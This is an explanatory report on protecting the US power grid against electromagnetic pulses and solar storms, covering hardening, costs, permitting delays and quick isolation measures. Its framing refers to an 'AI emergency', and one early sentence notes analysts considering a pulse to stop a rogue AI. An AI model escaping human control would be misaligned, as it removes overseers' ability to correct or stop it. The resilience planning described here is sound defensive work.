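No federal rule requires utilities to protect the grid against an electromagnetic pulse, and experts still disagree about how much damage one would do. Utilities do have deadlines for dealing with solar storms, which threaten transformers in a similar way. A pulse can reach millions of square miles at once, and concrete shelters don't stop it. A utility can protect a substation's electronics with filters, shielded cable and better grounding, none of which depends on transformer factories. Yet in November 2020, only one of the 19 substations in a pilot program run by the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) was in service. EPRI does not seem to have published a newer count.

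A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) comes from a nuclear explosion more than 30 kilometers above the ground. It seems less likely to be part of an AI emergency than a cyberattack or sabotage, although some analysts have considered setting one off to stop a rogue AI.

### One explosion, three pulses

Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules about 30 kilometers up. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, and their motion produces the first pulse, E1. Two slower pulses follow. The field strengths and times below come from EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*.

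| Pulse | Timing | Peak field | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Rises in 2.5 billionths of a second | Up to 50,000 volts per meter | Relays and other electronics |
| E2 | From a millionth to about a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per meter | Little, because it resembles nearby lightning |
| E3 | From one second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Transformers and the stability of the whole grid |

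E1 can hit electronics directly, but the larger risk comes from cables, which act as antennas and carry the surge into connected equipment. Older electromechanical relays resist E1 well, according to *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (Humphreys, 2022), a report for the US Congress. Utilities have mostly replaced them with digital relays, so modernizing the grid has made it more vulnerable. Existing lightning protection should handle E2, unless E1 has already damaged that protection.

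E3 begins when the fireball and its electrically charged debris distort the Earth's magnetic field. E3's electric field is about a million times weaker than E1's, but it acts along the whole length of a power line. At 35 volts per kilometer, 7,000 volts would drive current through a 200-kilometer line parallel to the field. This nearly direct current enters and leaves the line through the ground connections of the transformers at each end.

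A transformer's core is designed for current that reverses many times a second. A steady current magnetizes the core in one direction until it can't be magnetized further. The transformer then heats up, distorts the current in ways that can trip relays, and draws extra power that the grid needs to maintain its voltage. If this happens to enough transformers at once, the voltage collapses and causes a blackout.

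A geomagnetic disturbance, the effect of a solar storm on the Earth's magnetic field, drives the same kind of current. The disturbance is usually weaker than E3 but can last for hours, which gives transformers more time to overheat. Solar storms are strongest toward the poles, while E3 is strongest toward the equator. A device that blocks these currents protects against both, but a utility in Florida has much less reason to buy one for solar storms than a utility in Minnesota.

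Nobody has measured the effect of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) on a modern grid. In 1962 an American test knocked out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, 900 miles away, and Soviet tests over Kazakhstan reportedly damaged power and communications equipment, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. A treaty ended such tests the following year, and researchers have since relied on models and laboratory work, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

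### What the 2019 study found

In April 2019 EPRI published a three-year study of what a HEMP would do to the American transmission system. More than 60 utilities supported it. The researchers modeled the surges that E1 would send into digital relays, then tested real relays in a laboratory to find out what surges made them fail. They compared the two to estimate how many relays would fail in an attack.

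A moderately powerful E1 could disrupt or damage the relays at about 5 percent of the line terminals in one of the country's large interconnected grids, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. A more severe one could affect about 15 percent. EPRI did not expect E1 alone to immediately black out one of these grids entirely, but it called that finding inconclusive because nobody knows how a grid with so many damaged relays would behave.

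E3 could cause a blackout across several states. EPRI did not expect it to damage many transformers immediately, because the currents would stop before most transformers overheated. The two pulses together would be worse than either alone, since operators would have to restart the grid with some relays and controls broken. Even so, EPRI concluded that its findings did not support fears of a nationwide blackout lasting years.

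### Why others expect far worse

The EMP Commission, an expert panel that Congress created in 2000 and that issued its last report in 2017, described HEMP as a threat to the country's existence. Tommy Waller and Douglas Ellsworth of the Secure the Grid Coalition similarly warn in *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) that an extreme solar storm could collapse the grid and kill millions of people, and that E3 would drive the same damaging currents.

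The most detailed criticism of EPRI's study is the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019). The task force is a US Air Force group with more than 360 members from the military, government, universities and industry. It traces the difference between EPRI and the Commission to a few assumptions:

| Assumption | EPRI | The Commission or the task force |
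|---|---|---|
| Height of the explosion, for E1 | 200 km | 75 km |
| Peak E3 field | About 35 volts per kilometer | 85 volts per kilometer |
| Surge at which relays begin to fail | 15,000 volts | 3,000 to 5,000 volts |
| Number of weapons | One | Possibly several |
| Parts of the grid | Transmission only | Also power plants, local distribution and communications |

The task force calculates that exploding the weapon at 200 kilometers instead of 75 lowers the peak E1 field by about 65 percent. But the lower explosion affects a smaller area. By simple geometry, it is above the horizon for about 1.1 million square miles, compared with 3 million for the higher one. An attacker therefore has to choose between a strong pulse and a wide one unless they have several weapons. EPRI's more severe case also covers part of the difference.

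An attacker would not need an especially large weapon. Humphreys cites Defense Department figures that put the peak electric field at 18,000 volts per meter for a 10-kiloton weapon detonated at its best height, and at 57,000 for a weapon a hundred times more powerful.

Both relay results could be correct. The Commission's tests date from 2003, and EPRI did not disclose which makes and models it tested 16 years later. The grid has more than a million relays, and neither side knows how many of each model are in use. Relays of the same model may also respond differently. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, by two US Army officers, explains that a pulse can destroy one device and spare an identical one a few meters away that faces a slightly different direction.

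For E3, the Commission used Soviet test data, while EPRI used a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2021 the Department of Energy published its own test levels, including 50 volts per kilometer for the later part of E3, which matters most to the grid. It said these levels might be up to twice the threat it expected. But Waller and Ellsworth report that an international standards body raised its recommended E3 level to 85 volts per kilometer in May 2025, so experts have not settled on the lower figure.

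The strongest objection is that EPRI left out power plants, without which the transmission system has no power to deliver. Humphreys describes preliminary field testing at a working plant, which found that E1 would probably disrupt or damage typical plants. The task force also points out that EPRI expected the eastern grid to lose less than half as much load as it lost in the 2003 blackout, which began when power lines touched trees.

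EPRI's claim about transformers is plausible for a single weapon. A separate 2019 study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory also predicted limited transformer losses, provided that controls and communications kept working. But EPRI's study covered only transmission, so it could not fully support EPRI's reassurance about long blackouts. The Commission's worst case depends on many kinds of equipment failing together, which nobody has tested either.

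Even limited transformer damage would be serious, given the wait for replacements. Waller and Ellsworth count roughly 6,000 vulnerable transformers in the United States. If 1 percent failed, utilities would need 60 replacements at once, but the factory in the earlier example builds only 40 a year.

### Hardening one substation against E1

EPRI began its pilot program just before it published the 2019 study. At each site, engineers first choose how strong a pulse to plan for, within EPRI's range of 25,000 to 50,000 volts per meter. Laboratory staff test relays, battery chargers and other devices to failure with electrical surges, while a field team measures how much the control building's walls weaken a radio signal. Modelers then build a three-dimensional model of the substation, including its lines, metal conductors and control cables, and calculate the surge that would reach each device.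 Any device that would receive a stronger surge than it can withstand needs protection.

The design usually combines several measures. Filters and surge protectors go on the wires that enter each relay. Crews can replace ordinary control cable with shielded cable, grounded at both ends so that the surge flows along the shield instead of the wires inside. They can also use fiber optics, which carry signals as light and so do not pick up the surge. The control building may need better shielding and grounding. Engineers then write equipment specifications, detailed drawings and installation instructions, and after the work they test whether the protection performs as the model predicted.

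CenterPoint Energy, the Houston utility that hosted the spare transformer demonstration, finished first. It put its relays inside a shielded module in the control building. Small units in shielded boxes at the circuit breakers convert measurements into digital signals, which fiber-optic cables carry to the relays. EPRI tested the module in a field of 50,000 volts per meter before CenterPoint put it into service.

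By November 2020, about 19 months after the program began, 14 of the 19 sites had finished assessment and moved on to design. Only CenterPoint's was in service. This suggests that a first site can be ready in roughly 19 months, though CenterPoint may have had a head start. At that speed, an E1 retrofit would take almost two years less than the 41-month transformer project described earlier.

An existing control building may not need every protection at once. *Hardening the Power System from HEMP and IEMI*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes a cheaper method in which a utility compares the strength of radio, television and cellphone signals inside and outside its buildings. The electronics can keep running during the test. Crews then reduce the worst leaks, with wire mesh over windows or gaskets around doors, and measure again.

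The U.S. Department of Energy has its own pilots for HEMP and solar storms, covering two power plants, four substations, a distribution project and a natural gas pipeline system. It does not say how many are complete. Together with EPRI's 19 sites, that makes at most 23 pilot substations out of tens of thousands nationwide. Utilities may have hardened others on their own, but they do not have to report it and there is no central database, so nobody can calculate the country's coverage.

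### Blocking the slow currents

Relay filters do not stop E3, but a utility can protect a transformer from it with a neutral blocking device, which puts a capacitor in the transformer's connection to the ground. The capacitor blocks steady current but lets alternating current through, so the transformer stays grounded for normal operation.

These devices have moved slowly from plans to substations. Slides from 2018 by the U.S. Department of Energy showed that EPRI had finished a market survey, a site-selection method, and equipment specifications for a federal trial. An environmental review for a device on a 500,000-volt transformer at the Weakley substation followed in August 2020, according to the department. In September 2022 the Western Area Power Administration, a federal power agency, installed its first device, at the White substation in South Dakota. MRO's *Protecting the Grid from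 Solar Storms* reports that this device switched on automatically four times during a solar storm that lasted about 12 hours.

That is good evidence that the device detects the current and responds as designed, but weaker evidence about E3, because the storm reached only the third level of a five-level scale.

Blocking current at one transformer can also send more of it through others nearby. In a presentation published by the CIGRE US National Committee (2022), part of an international association of grid engineers, a presenter promoting a different approach argued that a partial rollout would protect some transformers at the expense of others. The concern is still reasonable, and the federal trial also looked for sites where a device would have little effect on neighboring substations. A country that protected its transformers one at a time would need to recalculate the currents as it went.

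### From the first report to 2026

The two histories below cover similar currents in the same transformers. Only the solar-storm column contains deadlines that utilities have to meet.

| Year | Electromagnetic pulse | Solar storms |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | EMP Commission's first report | – |
| 2008 | Commission's report on critical infrastructure | – |
| 2013 | – | FERC orders mandatory standards |
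| 2016 | Department of Energy and EPRI publish a joint strategy | FERC approves TPL-007 and asks for deadlines |
| 2017 | Commission's final report | – |
| 2018 | Department of Homeland Security publishes a strategy | FERC approves a version with deadlines |
| 2019 | Executive order, EPRI study and first pilots | – |
| 2020 | One EPRI pilot in service | FERC approves the fourth version |
| 2021 | Department of Energy publishes test levels | – |
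| 2022 | Homeland Security publishes best practices | – |
| 2024 | – | Last requirements take effect |
| 2026 | New Hampshire committee hears a bill on protecting transformers | First fixes due under plans finished in January 2024 |

The executive order of March 26, 2019 was meant to speed up protection against EMP by directing federal agencies to assess the threat, test safeguards and find ways for companies to recover their costs. Congress wrote most of those tasks into law that year, with deadlines in 2020, but left out the one on cost recovery. It also repealed a provision for a new EMP Commission.

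Agencies missed several deadlines. Homeland Security was due to finish a pilot test by September 2020, but its contract with Los Alamos ran until July 2021. The Department of Energy had a year from the order to specify the strength and shape of the pulse that companies should test against, but it took almost 22 months. The emergency management agency held its national exercise on time. All of these deadlines applied to the government, and none required a utility to install anything.

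States have begun to act on their own. The Secure the Grid Coalition is promoting model legislation, and a New Hampshire committee heard one version in January 2026.

### What the solar-storm standard requires

FERC ordered NERC to write standards for solar storms in May 2013 and approved the first version of TPL-007 in September 2016. FERC also told NERC to add deadlines, which NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020) sets out. A utility whose assessment reveals a problem has one year to write a corrective plan, then two years to make changes that need no new hardware and four years to make those that do. Under the fourth version, the utility must request any extension, and officials decide each case separately.

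The last requirements took effect on January 1, 2024, according to NERC's *Informational Filing of North American Electric Reliability Corporation*. The *CMEP January 2024 Update Letter* (2024), which the regional regulator ReliabilityFirst sent to utilities, gives the same date for the rules on corrective plans. A utility that finished its plan that day had until January 2026 to make the simpler changes and has until January 2028 to install new hardware. The 2028 deadline is 14 years and 8 months after FERC's original order.

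In December 2024 NERC reported that no utility had asked for an extension. This is weak evidence of how the work was going, since the first deadline in a plan finished in January 2024 was still more than a year away.

Meeting the standard also does not protect a transformer from E3. The main storm that utilities must plan for peaks at 8 volts per kilometer over Quebec and weakens to about 2 near Washington, while the Department of Energy's E3 test level is 50. Utilities that find no problem do not have to do anything, and some that find one may be able to solve it with operating procedures. Those procedures depend on a warning from space weather forecasters, and there would be no such warning before a nuclear explosion.

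Waller and Ellsworth think the standard is too weak even for solar storms. They say NERC used European data from 21 years without a major storm, then averaged it over wide areas, which hides local peaks. They cite research on a 1921 storm that estimates the electric field at one Connecticut site at about 19 volts per kilometer. FERC agreed with part of this criticism. In 2016 it told NERC not to rely only on averaged data, and utilities now have to assess a second storm scenario that includes local peaks.

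### What protection would cost

Waller and Ellsworth estimate that blocking devices for all 6,000 transformers would cost about $4 billion, or roughly $670,000 each. A large transformer can cost up to $10 million. At that price, the devices would pay for themselves if they saved one transformer in every 15, even without counting the cost of a blackout. EPRI expects far fewer transformers to fail than that, but the devices should also make a voltage collapse less likely.

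The estimate covers E3 and solar storms but not protecting relays against E1. The coalition campaigns for these devices and recommends one brand, SolidGround, but says it takes no money from companies that would profit. Waller and Ellsworth also claim that the devices would save the country about $10 billion a year in losses from routine solar weather. If so, they would pay for themselves in about five months, yet utilities have not rushed to buy them. Either the claimed savings are much too high or most of the losses fall on customers.

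EPRI has different interests, because its member utilities would initially have to pay for hardening, even if customers covered the bill later. EPRI Journal (2017) quoted an expert who said that grid control rooms cost tens of millions of dollars and that HEMP protection adds significantly to the price. EPRI has also called the military's methods very costly and unsuited to substations. Humphreys, who works for Congress, describes shielding, grounding and insulating control lines as relatively simple and inexpensive ways to reduce the risk from E1, though not eliminate it.

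EPRI ran its pilots partly to collect realistic costs, but no figure per substation seems to be public. EPRI lists a price of $70,000 for the largest utilities and $30,000 for others to join its research on local distribution systems. The fee covers guidance and software but not equipment.

### Which explanations hold up

Uncertainty about the risk explains some of the delay. George Baker, who advised the EMP Commission, told the Senate in 2019 that utilities feared buying protection that later rules would make obsolete. But EPRI and the task force agree that relays need protection against E1. EPRI recommended it, and the task force said EPRI's own tests showed the need. Their dispute is a better reason to put off buying thousands of blocking devices than to leave relays unprotected.

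Power plants have serious trouble recovering the cost of hardening. Federal rules let the owners of transmission lines pass that cost on to customers, but a plant that sells power in a competitive market has to absorb it or raise its price above its rivals'. The task force suspects that EPRI studied transmission first because money was available for it. However, most transmission owners have not hardened their systems either, so being able to recover the cost is not enough to get the work done.

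Utilities also worry that new protections could interfere with existing ones, and EEI, the Edison Electric Institute, wanted pilots to make sure they would not. The concern is sensible because many relays use the voltage and current on a line to estimate how far away a fault is, and a neutral blocking device, which puts a capacitor in a transformer's ground connection, can change those readings. Piesciorovsky and Tarditi studied this problem at Oak Ridge in *Modeling the impact of GIC neutral blocking devices*, and the laboratory was still working on it in October 2025, when it presented *Impact of Geomagnetic Induced Current Neutral Blocking Devices on Distance Relays*. These questions justify a few years of trials, but they apply mainly to blocking devices, not to shielded cable or fiber optics, which are already familiar in substations.

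A shortage of engineers would limit a large program more than it has limited the small one so far. EPRI says project teams must include HEMP specialists and that badly designed protection can cause new problems. EPRI sells that expertise, so it has a reason to stress the point, but the task force also describes the field as a small community. The supplier of SolidGround now spends most of its time on foreign customers, according to the Secure the Grid Coalition's *Addendum to STG Coalition Speed to Power RFI Response* (2026). If American utilities all bought at once, they might have to wait for both the devices and the engineers to design systems around them.

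The lack of a binding standard probably matters most. In 2012 NERC told Congress that a HEMP attack would be an act of war and that defending against it was therefore the federal government's job. The government has mostly relied on voluntary action, so each side can wait for the other. With solar storms, the same utilities had the same doubts about models, costs and side effects, but FERC required them to carry out assessments.

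If FERC ordered a HEMP standard in January 2027 and it took as long as TPL-007, utilities would have until about September 2041 to install the hardware. A rule that covered only relays and control buildings could take less time, because the Department of Energy has already published test levels and CenterPoint has shown that a design can meet the E1 level.

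## How much time do permits and construction add?

Hardening inside an existing substation fence usually needs little outside approval, so permits seldom determine its completion date. New transmission lines often need years of approvals. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took 18 years from its first federal application to full operation, of which building and testing took about three. A law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 should shorten federal reviews and limit lawsuits, but it doesn't increase the number of trained line crews or the weeks in which a utility can safely switch equipment off.

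### Which work needs which approval

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they build, fund or permit. A utility that uses its own money to put filters on relays in its own building usually needs no federal decision, so the act doesn't apply. The act does apply to a power line across federal land, because the line needs federal approval.

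The depth of an environmental review depends on the project's likely harm. According to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026), the lightest review takes days or weeks. An environmental assessment has a legal limit of one year. An environmental impact statement, for projects likely to have significant effects, has a limit of two years, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex.

State and local rules vary, so this table is only a rough guide for American utilities:

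| Work | Usual approvals | What normally sets the finishing date |
|---|---|---|
| Relays, filters, shielded cable | Few or none outside the utility | Engineering, crews and outages |
| Wall or barrier inside the fence | Sometimes a local building permit | Design, materials and outages |
| Replacement transformer on the old foundation | Mainly road permits for delivery | The factory |
| New wires on existing towers | Often a light review | Crews and outages |
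| New substation | Local zoning, sometimes state approval | The permit or the transformer |
| Buried line | Street, river and wetland permits, landowners' consent | Permits on a difficult route, otherwise digging |
| Large backup power plant | Air-quality permit, local consent | The permit or the generating equipment |
| Long new transmission line | Every state on the route, land rights, often federal review | Permitting |

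Federal utilities are an exception to the top half of the table. Even the single blocking device planned for the Weakley substation went through an environmental review.

Burying a power line protects it from gunfire and most storms but makes it harder to approve, because crossing a stream then takes a trench or a drilled tunnel instead of a span between two towers. The Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year after an application is complete to decide whether to permit a major new source of pollution, such as a large backup plant.

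If a utility orders equipment early, a permit delays the project only when it takes longer than the equipment's delivery. Half of the federal environmental impact statements finished in 2024 took less than 2.2 years (about 26 months), compared with the 29-month average wait for a power transformer. So a new substation could complete a full federal review before its transformer arrives.

### From a route to a working line

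The developer of a new line first chooses a route. If the line needs federal approval, the lead agency publishes a notice of intent, asks the public what to study, issues a draft impact statement and then a final one, and then makes its formal decision.

States decide separately and hold most of the authority over where transmission lines go, and critics object that one state can block a line its neighbors support, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). A state commission typically decides whether the line is needed and whether the route is acceptable. The developer also has to buy rights to cross private land, or ask a court to force a sale where the law allows it. Opponents can sue over the approvals. Crews then build access roads, foundations and towers, string the wires, and test the line with the substations at each end.

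A developer can work on several of these steps at once, but changing the route can undo progress on all of them because it brings new landowners, wildlife surveys and state hearings. According to the Federal Permitting Dashboard, the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, needed extra time for SunZia's historic-preservation review because the route had changed.

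### SunZia's 18 years

SunZia's developers applied to the bureau in June 2008 and expected the first phase to be operating by 2013. The dates below for the first approval, the land agreement and testing come from WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid.

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 – January 2015 | First federal review, ending in approval | 6 years 7 months |
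| January 2015 – September 2016 | Agreement on the right to cross federal land | 1 year 7 months |
| September 2016 – 2021 | State approvals, search for customers, new route | about 5 years |
| 2021 – May 2023 | Federal review of the new route | about 2 years |
| 2023 – 2025 | Construction | about 2 years |
| 2025 – June 2026 | Testing, then full operation | about 1 year |

The two federal reviews took about eight and a half years, nearly half of the total. Some of that time went to redesigning the route. The Defense Department objected to the original path, which ran near a missile range in New Mexico. Senator Martin Heinrich's office says he mediated between the department and the bureau from 2009 to 2012. The first approval did not resolve the concerns, which eventually led the developer to apply again with a different route, according to Butler Eagle's *U.S. greenlights major transmission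 line for renewable energy in Western states*.

The five years after 2016 are the hardest to divide between permitting and other causes of delay. New Mexico's regulator rejected the route in 2018, which was a permitting delay, but the developers also needed customers for the line. Financing came late because lenders seldom commit billions to a line that may not get its permits. Pattern Energy, which built SunZia, completed its financing in December 2023, after construction had begun. Reuters' *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* (2026) puts the cost of the line and its wind farm at $11 billion.

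If the first federal review had taken two years and nothing else had changed, SunZia would have started about four and a half years sooner, but it would still have taken more than 13 years. Getting the Defense Department to agree to a route before the first application might have saved more time, since it could also have avoided the second review.

SunZia, a 550-mile line that crosses two states, is an extreme case, and supporters of the new law chose it as an example for that reason. A 20-mile line between two substations, on private land in one state, might need no federal impact statement.

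### What the official figures leave out

The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) seems to have the most recent government-wide figures. For environmental impact statements finished in 2024, the median time from the notice of intent to the final statement was 2.2 years, 28 percent less than in 2020.

Those figures exclude the work before the notice and everything after the final statement, including the agency's decision, land agreements, state approvals and lawsuits. For SunZia, the measured period would have started after the 2008 application and ended before the 2015 approval. The figures also exclude projects that developers abandon during the review. In an earlier edition, the Council on Environmental Quality (2018) noted 108 final statements that had led to no decision. These had taken five years on average, so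 counting only successful projects would make the process look faster than it is.

Critics of the process also misuse the figures. C3 News Magazine, published by a conservative climate group, points out that 61 percent of the statements completed since June 2023, when Congress set the two-year limit, took longer than two years. But the data end in December 2024, so any statement that took more than two years must have begun before the limit existed. The figure therefore shows how slow the old process was, not whether agencies are meeting the new deadline.

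### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had thrown out the railway's approval, partly because the agency's environmental review did not fully cover the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study, and held that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects. It was the first Supreme Court case in two decades on the scope of these reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

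Under the ruling, an agency can probably study a transmission line without studying every power plant that might connect to it. Opponents will also find it harder to win by arguing that a statement left something out. The ruling does not affect state approvals or other federal laws, such as those protecting wetlands and endangered species.

Congress amended NEPA in July 2025 so that developers can pay a fee for a faster review, with a limit of six months for an assessment and one year for an impact statement. In January 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality finished repealing the regulations that all agencies had shared. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency now relies mainly on its own procedures. This could speed up projects that involve only one agency, but developers of a line that crosses land managed by several agencies may have to reconcile different rules.

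Congress then considered two bills that would go further. The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025. The bill would have focused reviews on a project's direct effects and encouraged agencies to reuse older studies, according to the California State Association of Counties' *Federal Update*. Congress instead enacted the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62–33 in November 2026 and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026).

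BAAJA is now law, but agencies have only begun to put it into effect. Several of its provisions matter for hardening:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue over an energy project, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).
- Agencies will find it harder to revoke a permit after issuing it (Geman (2026), in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*).
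- Projects that put new wires on an existing route are exempt from NEPA review, as St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, explains.
- A developer can take certain lines to FERC if a state has neither approved nor rejected them after a year.

The exemption for new wires could help soonest, because these projects need neither a new route nor a new review. A 2024 study cited by St. John found that widespread rewiring with advanced cables could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds transmission capacity by 2035. More capacity makes it easier to send power around a damaged substation. But the new wires follow the same route and end at the same substations, so they protect less against sabotage than a separate line would.

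With a 150-day limit, a developer learns sooner whether a lawsuit is coming, but the limit doesn't by itself shorten a case filed on time. EconoTimes also lists one-year and two-year deadlines for reviews, the same as the limits set in 2023. Any extra speed will therefore have to come mostly from narrower reviews and fewer lawsuits. The federal route around a state that doesn't respond may be slow at first, since FERC has to fit it into a large new workload (McCarthy, 2026, *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*).

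### Deadlines in Europe

The European Union already limits permitting for its priority cross-border energy projects to 42 months, with up to 24 before the formal application and 18 after it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed wider rules in its European Grids Package. They would limit permitting to about two years for most grid projects, with extensions in exceptional cases, and would treat an authority's silence at some stages as approval. The proposal needed approval from member governments and the European Parliament, and each country would then have to write the rules into its own law.

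The European limits apply to the whole permitting procedure, including national consents, while the American two-year limit covers only the federal environmental study. A limit like Europe's would have helped SunZia more, because it would also have covered state permitting. But a deadline doesn't provide the staff to meet it, and an approval that takes effect because an authority didn't answer in time might be easier to overturn in court.

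### Is review really what causes the delay?

Supporters of faster permitting cite delays from lawsuits. *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, from Representative Scott Peters's office, puts the average delay from litigation at nearly four years. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental rules, found that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay and that up to 98 percent of federal decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement.

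Both could be right because they describe different projects. Most federal decisions concern small or routine work, while a long transmission line is one of the few projects that need a full environmental impact statement. Stanford researchers Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects that completed one between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 percent of them in court, and 31 percent of the transmission lines.

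If each of those lawsuits delayed a line by four years, the average delay across all lines would be about 15 months. That is probably too high, because a lawsuit doesn't always stop construction. Tribes and conservation groups sued over SunZia's route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley in January 2024, and an appeals court revived their case in May 2025, but crews finished the line. For the tribes, this is an argument against building so fast, because winning in court cannot restore a historic site that construction has already damaged.

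Review can also catch expensive mistakes. A line that interfered with missile tests would have worked against national security, and changing its route during planning cost much less than moving towers would have. Ukraine's shelter program, with its unfinished designs, shows what can happen without enough checking.

The evidence supports faster review for work on land that utilities already use, where a new study is unlikely to find much. The evidence for shortening the study of a new route is weaker. For new routes, settling objections early looks more useful than a tighter deadline, because a developer who learns about a missile range in the first month can still easily choose another path.

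Emergency exemptions can shorten permitting further. After the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles, California's governor suspended state environmental review for utilities rebuilding in the burned areas, including work to bury power lines. Crews still needed time to dig the trenches. If a project takes 6 months to design, 12 to permit and 10 to build, eliminating the permit would still leave 16 months of design and construction.

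### Permission to charge customers

A utility with every building permit may still lack permission to recover the cost of construction. Regulated utilities recover their costs through customers' bills, and a state commission decides which costs are reasonable. Its review commonly takes most of a year. A utility can build before the commission decides, but the utility's shareholders pay if the commission refuses.

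Waiting for a rate case matters most for cheap, quick work. A 10-month rate case before construction would double the time needed for the substation wall described earlier, from 10 months to 20, but would add only about a quarter to the 41-month transformer project. Rate cases mainly delay local distribution companies, because transmission owners recover their costs under federal rules.

Commissions have good reason to check spending, as the overpriced shelters in Ukraine showed. But a commission could approve a list of standard protections and maximum prices in advance, so a utility would not need to justify each wall separately.

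A transmission line between regions can stall even with all its permits if each region expects the other's customers to pay for it. In *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026), Representative Josh Harder said the bill's cost-sharing rules were probably its most important part.

### Crews, outages and seasons

SunZia and its wind farm supported more than 2,000 construction jobs. A line worker's apprenticeship usually takes about four years, so someone who started training at the first sign of danger would still be an apprentice when the 41-month transformer project ended. Utilities can borrow crews from one another, as they do after hurricanes, but this doesn't increase the number of workers nationally, so it wouldn't relieve a shortage if every utility were hardening its substations at once. Data centers also compete for electricians and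 engineers.

Scheduled outages limit the work even when there are enough crews. Suppose a region has 30 substations to harden, and each needs one month with a major transformer switched off. Demand is low enough for this only during two months in spring and two in autumn, and the grid can spare only three transformers at a time. The region can then finish 12 substations a year, so the program takes two and a half years however quickly the permits arrive. Switching off five at a time would cut that to a year and a half, but the grid would have less margin if something else failed.

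A utility can reduce the number of outages by combining jobs. If crews replace relays, fit a blocking device and build a fire wall during the same month, the substation needs one outage instead of three. But all the designs and equipment have to be ready before the outage starts, and one late part can delay the work until the next season.

Weather and wildlife restrict work on new lines. On marshy ground, crews may have to wait for a freeze or lay temporary mats to support their machines. Permits often ban tree clearing while birds are nesting, and utilities may stop work that throws sparks when the fire risk is high. Snow can cover mountain access roads for months. A permit that arrives a few weeks late can therefore delay a line by most of a year if crews miss the season for clearing the route.

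## What protection can be added in weeks or months?

Some protection needs no custom equipment, new route or long outage. In weeks, a utility can take its controls off the internet, copy its relay settings to offline storage and fill its fuel tanks. In months, it can train staff to run equipment by hand and install small generators. Large generators usually take more than a year to get, partly because of demand from data centers. These measures can keep water, hospitals and phones working during a blackout and make the grid easier to restart, but they don't replace a destroyed transformer.

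The generator delivery times below come from a supplier's 2026 list. The other times are rough estimates for one utility or site.

| Measure | Time to set up | What it protects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | Hours to weeks | Equipment that hackers could reach remotely | Until someone reconnects them |
| Offline copies of settings and software | Weeks | The ability to rebuild damaged controls | Until the settings change |
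| Practiced manual operation | Weeks to months | Basic water and power service | Days to weeks, depending on staff |
| Rented generator | Weeks, if one is available | A pumping station, clinic or phone exchange | As long as fuel arrives |
| New diesel generator, up to 1,000 kW | 3–9 months, plus installation | A mid-sized site | As long as fuel arrives |
| New diesel generator, 1,250 kW or more | 12–16 months, plus installation | A large hospital or water plant | As long as fuel arrives |
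| Black-start drills | Weeks to months | The ability to restart the grid | Until the grid or staff changes |
| Spare relays in shielded storage | Weeks to months | Repairs after a pulse or cyberattack | Until the spares run out |

### Running without outside help

On May 5, 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, its guidance on keeping essential services running through a conflict. Under the guidance, operators should plan for unreliable telecoms and suppliers and assume that intruders already have some access to their operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The guidance is not binding, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

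CI Fortify has two goals, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting the control systems from business networks and outside companies while still delivering the service. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to be able to do this safely "for weeks to months." Recovery means restoring or replacing whatever the attackers damage.

A July guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), written with CISA and other partners, breaks isolation into six steps. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service. It then lists its most important customers and sets a target for them, such as a number of megawatts. Next it groups its systems by importance and exposure, maps every connection to the vital ones, and builds points where staff can cut those connections. Finally, it writes a plan, tests it and keeps a paper copy.

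The guide includes a plan for a fictional transmission company that disconnects in five stages, with the trigger for each decided in advance. Remote workers lose access to the controls first, followed by staff connecting from the company's own offices. The company then cuts all links between control systems and other networks, then the less important links to other utilities, and finally everything else. A staged plan suits an AI emergency with unclear early signs, because the first stages disrupt little if the alarm proves false.

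A utility can turn off remote access in a day, but full isolation takes much longer because vital systems need their own switches and servers, and sometimes their own fiber between sites. CISA expects isolation and recovery to reduce the threat "within the next few years." Castellanos writes in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* that most utilities assume they are more isolated than they are, and that audits often find undisclosed connections. Castellanos works for a security company, which benefits from such audits.

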